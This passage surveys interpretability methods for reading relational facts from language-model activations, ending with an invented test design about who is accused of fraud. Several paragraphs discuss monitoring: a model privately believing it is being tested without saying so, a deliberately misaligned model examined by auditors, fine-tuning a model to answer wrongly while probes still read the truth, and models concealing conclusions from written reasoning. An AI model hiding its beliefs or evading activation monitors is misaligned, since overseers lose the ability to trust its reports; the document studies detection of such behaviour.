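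Attribution graphs make such intermediate steps easier to see. Lindsey and colleagues used them in their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. For one prompt, a graph shows which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. It can therefore reveal a route from "Lang" to the answer, which a list can't. But the standard method takes the model's attention weights as given. The graph shows that the answer drew on information from Lang's name, but it doesn't explain why attention selected Lang and not Berg, which is the part that depends on their roles. (Anthropic researchers have since worked on extending the graphs to attention.)

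### Changing the activations

Patching tests what a pattern does, which avoids the question of what it looks like. Causal tracing, the version that Meng and colleagues used to find stored facts, disrupts the activations for a name such as "the Eiffel Tower" and then restores them in one place at a time to see which restoration brings back "Paris". Researchers edited the layers this identified to make a model place the tower in Rome. The edit affected more than one sentence, since the model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

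Chalmers doubts that the method has found a robust representation of the proposition. After the edit, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" does not produce the Eiffel Tower, and the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. The Rome example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model may store a relational fact separately in each direction. The dependence on particular words is harder to dismiss. Causal tracing also tests one fact at a time, and researchers have to name that fact in advance.

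A patch that changes a model's answer hasn't necessarily changed a relation. If a patch makes a model name Berg as the accused, the patch may have copied her name into the answer or just weakened the information about Lang. Dai and colleagues' experiments are more informative because the team changed the position for an entity or a relation and predicted which answer would replace the original.

### Tools that turn activations into text

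A tool that describes activations in sentences could in principle avoid the main weakness of a list, because a sentence can express a relation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Both get a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

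The descriptions became more informative during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For example, they included user traits that the model could infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. Anthropic used the tool to examine Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Automated auditors that used the tool were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than auditors without it.

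Believing that one is being tested is an attitude to a proposition, so these tools can express more than concepts, but that doesn't show that they get roles right. The training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can rebuild the activation. It doesn't directly reward accuracy, and the reward for correct roles could be small. In the earlier three-number example, (10, 3, 1) stood for "The lawyer saved the author" and (10, 3, −1) for the same sentence with the people swapped. A description with the roles reversed would produce a squared error of 4, compared with a total squared length of 110, so it would still reproduce more than 96% of the activation by this measure.

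A description can also be right for the wrong reason. The tool that writes it is a language model with its own associations, and it may fill a gap with whatever is more likely. If it detects "journalist", "builder" and "fraud trial", it will probably write that the journalist covered the trial. A fair test would include the unlikely case, in which the builder writes about the trial and the journalist is the defendant. No such test of these descriptions seems to have been published, so we don't know how often they reverse roles.

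Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely by breaking them down into interpretable components, and towards work that can help AI safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Translating activations into text has proved practical enough that Anthropic runs monitors based on it in production, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

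The need for such tools is also growing. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so what it does write may reveal less about what it has concluded. Chalmers had already warned that written reasoning can give false reasons for an answer and leave out important steps. If a model writes that Lang is the defendant, that is useful but inconclusive evidence about its beliefs.

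### Reading out whole propositions

The most direct attempt to read propositions from activations goes back to Li, Nye and Andreas (2021). *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* studied two earlier language models, BART and T5, on texts about small artificial worlds. In one world, instructions changed the contents of coloured beakers. Another was based on a text adventure game, where a key might be in a chest.

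To probe the language model, the researchers write a proposition as a sentence, such as "the key is in the chest", and encode it with the model. A classifier then compares this encoding with the model's activations for the relevant objects in the original text. For a beaker, it scores every possible combination of amount and colour and selects the best one. Chalmers reports that the probes succeeded at some places in the network, which suggests that those places represent the proposition.

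The method includes the relation between the objects, because "the key is in the chest" and "the key is on the chest" are different sentences. But the researchers have to provide each proposition before the probe can test it. The example also can't show whether a model distinguishes the objects' roles, because the model could infer that the key is inside the chest just from knowing that chests don't fit inside keys.

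#### Names, attributes and a subspace for binding

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, build propositions from smaller parts. Each of their passages describes two people and gives each one a country, an occupation and a favourite food. The method works as follows:

1. One probe looks for any of 60 first names at each token. Others look for 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods. Each probe returns a value or nothing.
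2. For each country, occupation or food it finds, the method measures how strongly the model has bound it to each name.
3. It attaches the value to the name with the strongest binding, giving pairs such as (Greg, Italy).
4. It fills in the relation from the type of value, so a country always means "lives in".

The second step uses the binding IDs that Feng and Steinhardt found earlier. The researchers first moved two people's IDs to their midpoint, so that the IDs no longer differed. They then added a change x to a name's activation and a change y to a country's, and measured the probability F(x, y) that the model answered correctly. The second derivatives of F show which pairs of changes together restore the right answer. These pairs define the binding subspace, in which a name and its attributes should have similar values. A subspace with 50 of the 5,120 dimensions was enough.

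The strength of the binding between tokens s and t is then

d(s, t) = Σ σᵢ² (uᵢ · h_s)(uᵢ · h_t)

where h_s and h_t are the activations at the two tokens, uᵢ is one of the 50 directions and σᵢ is its importance. With a single direction of importance 1, suppose Greg and Italy both have the value 2, and Laura has −2. Greg and Italy then score 4, while Laura and Italy score −4, so the method places Greg in Italy.

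The scores paired each name with its own country even when a single sentence said that Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively, so the pattern reflects more than which words share a sentence. When later sentences called the two people "the former" and "the latter", these expressions had the same bindings as the names they referred to.

#### Results on stories and translations

Feng and colleagues built the probes for Tulu 2 13B using simple template sentences and then tested them on harder text. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote each set of facts as a short story and translated the story into Spanish. For comparison, the researchers also asked Tulu 2 directly about each person.

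Each passage contains six propositions. The table gives the percentage of passages with all six right and nothing extra, followed by the average overlap, which is the number of propositions common to both lists divided by the number that appear in either:

| Passages | All right: asking | All right: probes | Overlap: asking | Overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
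| Stories | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with "Always answer the opposite." | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, with the same instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The overlap needs a baseline because a method gets some credit just for finding the right concepts. If it recognises every name and value but attaches all the values to one person, it gets three propositions right and three wrong. The two lists then contain nine different propositions between them, so the overlap is 3/9, or 0.33. When the researchers replaced the binding subspace with a random one, the overlap on templates was also 0.33, and no passage was completely right. The binding step therefore contributes far more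 than the concepts alone could.

Most of the errors on stories may come from missed concepts. The separate probes found the right names in 99% of stories, countries in 92%, occupations in 88% and foods in 85%, though the food probe managed only 58% in Spanish. If these errors were independent, all four probes would succeed in about 68% of stories. The full method got 55% completely right. But the errors probably cluster in the same difficult stories, which would make the binding step responsible for more of the failures.

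#### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

The lower half of the table shows the method's main advantage. An instruction to give opposite answers made the model's replies much less accurate but barely affected the probes. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to answer questions about Spanish passages incorrectly. The model then gave no correct answers. The probes still recovered most of the propositions, but they rarely got a whole passage right.

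In these two cases, the model unsurprisingly represented the passage correctly. It has to represent the right answer to give the opposite one, and the fine-tuning changed how it responds without training it to misread the text. The gender test, in which a passage may describe a male nurse and a female chief executive, is closer to the false accusations because an association from training conflicts with what the passage states. In that test, the probe's outputs were much less biased than the model's answers.

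The probes were still somewhat biased. Feng and colleagues conclude that the stereotype influences which gender the model binds to which job, and then influences the answer even when the binding is right. A tool that reads bindings can correct for the second effect but will reproduce the first. A binding between Berg's name and a crime would therefore not prove that the article accused her.

#### What the probes leave out

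For court reports, the method's greatest limitation is its final step, which infers the relation from the type of value. This works because each type has exactly one relation in these passages. If "Italy" could mean where Greg lives or where he was born, the probe would return (Greg, Italy) in both cases. A probe for crimes would likewise return (Berg, fraud) whether Berg reported on the fraud or committed it. Propositional probes therefore detect associations within a passage, and the researchers supply the relations.

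These probes would also do badly when two people are involved in the same crime, because the method attaches each mention of "fraud" to only one name and would leave out either the reporter or the defendant. Feng and colleagues say, citing Smolensky, that future probes could include the binding of fillers to roles. Dai and colleagues' cell-based representation adds a number for the relation, but another step has to connect that number to a meaning.

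When a passage mentioned three people, swapping the binding information of any two changed the answers as expected, but the similarity scores didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. Feng and colleagues warn that the method may be too noisy for more than two people, and most court reports mention more than that.

### Why stored facts are harder to read

All of these propositional probes depend on a passage. When a model reads that Greg lives in Italy, "Greg" and "Italy" both have activations that a probe can compare. If a user asks only "Who is Anna Berg?", no token stands for Paul Lang or the fraud trial. The model may have stored who reported on whom, but its activations may not contain that binding until a question requires it.

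Chalmers makes a related distinction between dispositional attitudes, which a neural network would encode in its weights, and occurrent ones, which are active at a given moment. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Likewise, a model answering a question about cooking can still have a false belief about Berg stored in its weights, but a monitor that reads activations during that conversation would not find it.

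Once Berg's name appears, the early layers add information about her, which may include a link to fraud. That information alone doesn't show what the link is. The LREs that extract an attribute from a name often seem to capture a broad property, such as "country of X", so a crime extracted from Berg's name could be one she covered rather than committed.

If researchers ask the model "Was Anna Berg accused of fraud?", a probe may find her name, the accusation and the crime bound together because the question itself connects them. The model has to represent the proposition even to answer "no". One way to correct for this is to ask the same question about an invented name and subtract the result, much as Staufer did with scrambled names. The remaining difference should reflect what the model has stored about Berg, though it could still be an association.

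Researchers can avoid suggesting the answer by asking an open question, such as "What was Anna Berg's part in the trial?", and reading the model's activation just before it answers. By then the model has combined the person with the relation. But the tool adds little to what the user is about to read, unless a filter hides the answer or the model has learned to conceal it.

Methods that work on passages don't obviously transfer to stored facts. Dai and colleagues found that the grids for passages on different subjects differ by fixed shifts, so a tool fitted to one subject can be adapted to another. But positions in their grid depend on the order in which a passage mentions people and relations, and a stored fact may come from hundreds of documents with different orders. A model may also store the link from Berg to the trial separately from the link from the trial to Berg, so a tool that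 reads one could miss the other.

### A test for Anna Berg

The following design is an illustration with invented names and numbers. It is meant to test whether a tool, such as a probe or text decoder, detects who is accused of fraud or only that a passage is about Berg, Lang and fraud.

**Balanced pairs.** Each passage appears in two versions that contain the same words but exchange the names. Researchers could develop the tool on sentences of these two forms:

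- Anna Berg reported that Paul Lang was accused of fraud.
- Paul Lang was accused of fraud, Anna Berg reported.

A tool that detects only concepts must give the same answer for both versions of a sentence, so it scores exactly 50%. The two forms also put the accused in different positions, so a tool can't succeed by always choosing the first name.

**Held-out sentence forms.** The tool could still succeed by choosing the last name before the word "accused". Researchers therefore test it on forms that they didn't use when developing it:

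- Anna Berg, who reported on Paul Lang, was accused of fraud.
- Anna Berg reported on Paul Lang, who was accused of fraud.

With both versions of all four forms, the possible tools would score as follows:

| What the tool does | Original forms | Held-out forms |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the concepts | 50% | 50% |
| Chooses the first name | 50% | 50% |
| Chooses the last name before "accused" | 100% | 50% |
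| Reads the role | 100% | 100% |

Without the held-out forms, we couldn't tell the last two tools apart. This is a practical concern, because Denning and colleagues' classifier often failed on sentence structures it hadn't been trained on. The test should also use new names, and the tool should read activations from the end of the passage, after the model has processed all of it.

Another pair of sentences gives both people the same name. The first is "The journalist Anna Berg reported that the builder Anna Berg was accused of fraud", and the second swaps the occupations. For each sentence, the tool must determine whether the journalist is accused. A tool that attaches the accusation to the name rather than the person again scores 50%. Current propositional probes have this weakness because they identify people by their first names. Including the sentence in which the journalist is accused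 also prevents a text decoder from succeeding by choosing the more likely story.

**An intervention.** A tool that passes all of these tests may have found information the model doesn't use. Researchers should therefore change the activations so that the tool's reading switches from Lang to Berg, and then question the model. The table compares the result they would hope for with one that would merely show damage:

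| Question and answer | Before | After changing the role | After mere damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands accused? Berg | 4% | 90% | 35% |
| Who needs a defence lawyer? Berg | 8% | 82% | 38% |
| What is the charge? Fraud | 97% | 95% | 45% |

The intervention should change the model's answer about who is accused but not its answer about the charge. The question about a lawyer tests whether the change also affects the model's reasoning, beyond its answer to a question worded like the passage. Dai and colleagues similarly avoided direct questions because a model can answer them by matching the wording. Researchers should also ask the model who reported on the case. If that answer changes from Berg to Lang, the intervention has swapped the two people, which is a less specific result than changing who is accused. Random changes of the same size should have very little effect.

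Stored facts need a separate version of the test. Researchers would invent several hundred pairs of people, randomly choose which person in each pair is the reporter, and fine-tune a model on varied articles about them. Every name would appear equally often with "fraud", so the roles couldn't be inferred from co-occurrence counts. They would then use the tool to read the model's activations on questions that mention one person from a pair but no crime, and again on questions that start from the case.

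Real newspapers are less balanced, so the researchers could repeat the experiment with reporters who each appear in forty articles and defendants who each appear in one. A tool that passed the balanced version might now identify some reporters as defendants. We could not tell from the model's answers alone whether the tool or the model was wrong, because an association can influence an answer even when the model has the role right. Repeating the intervention on those cases would help. If moving the reading back to "reporter" also corrects the model's answers, the model had probably stored the wrong role or confused it during recall.
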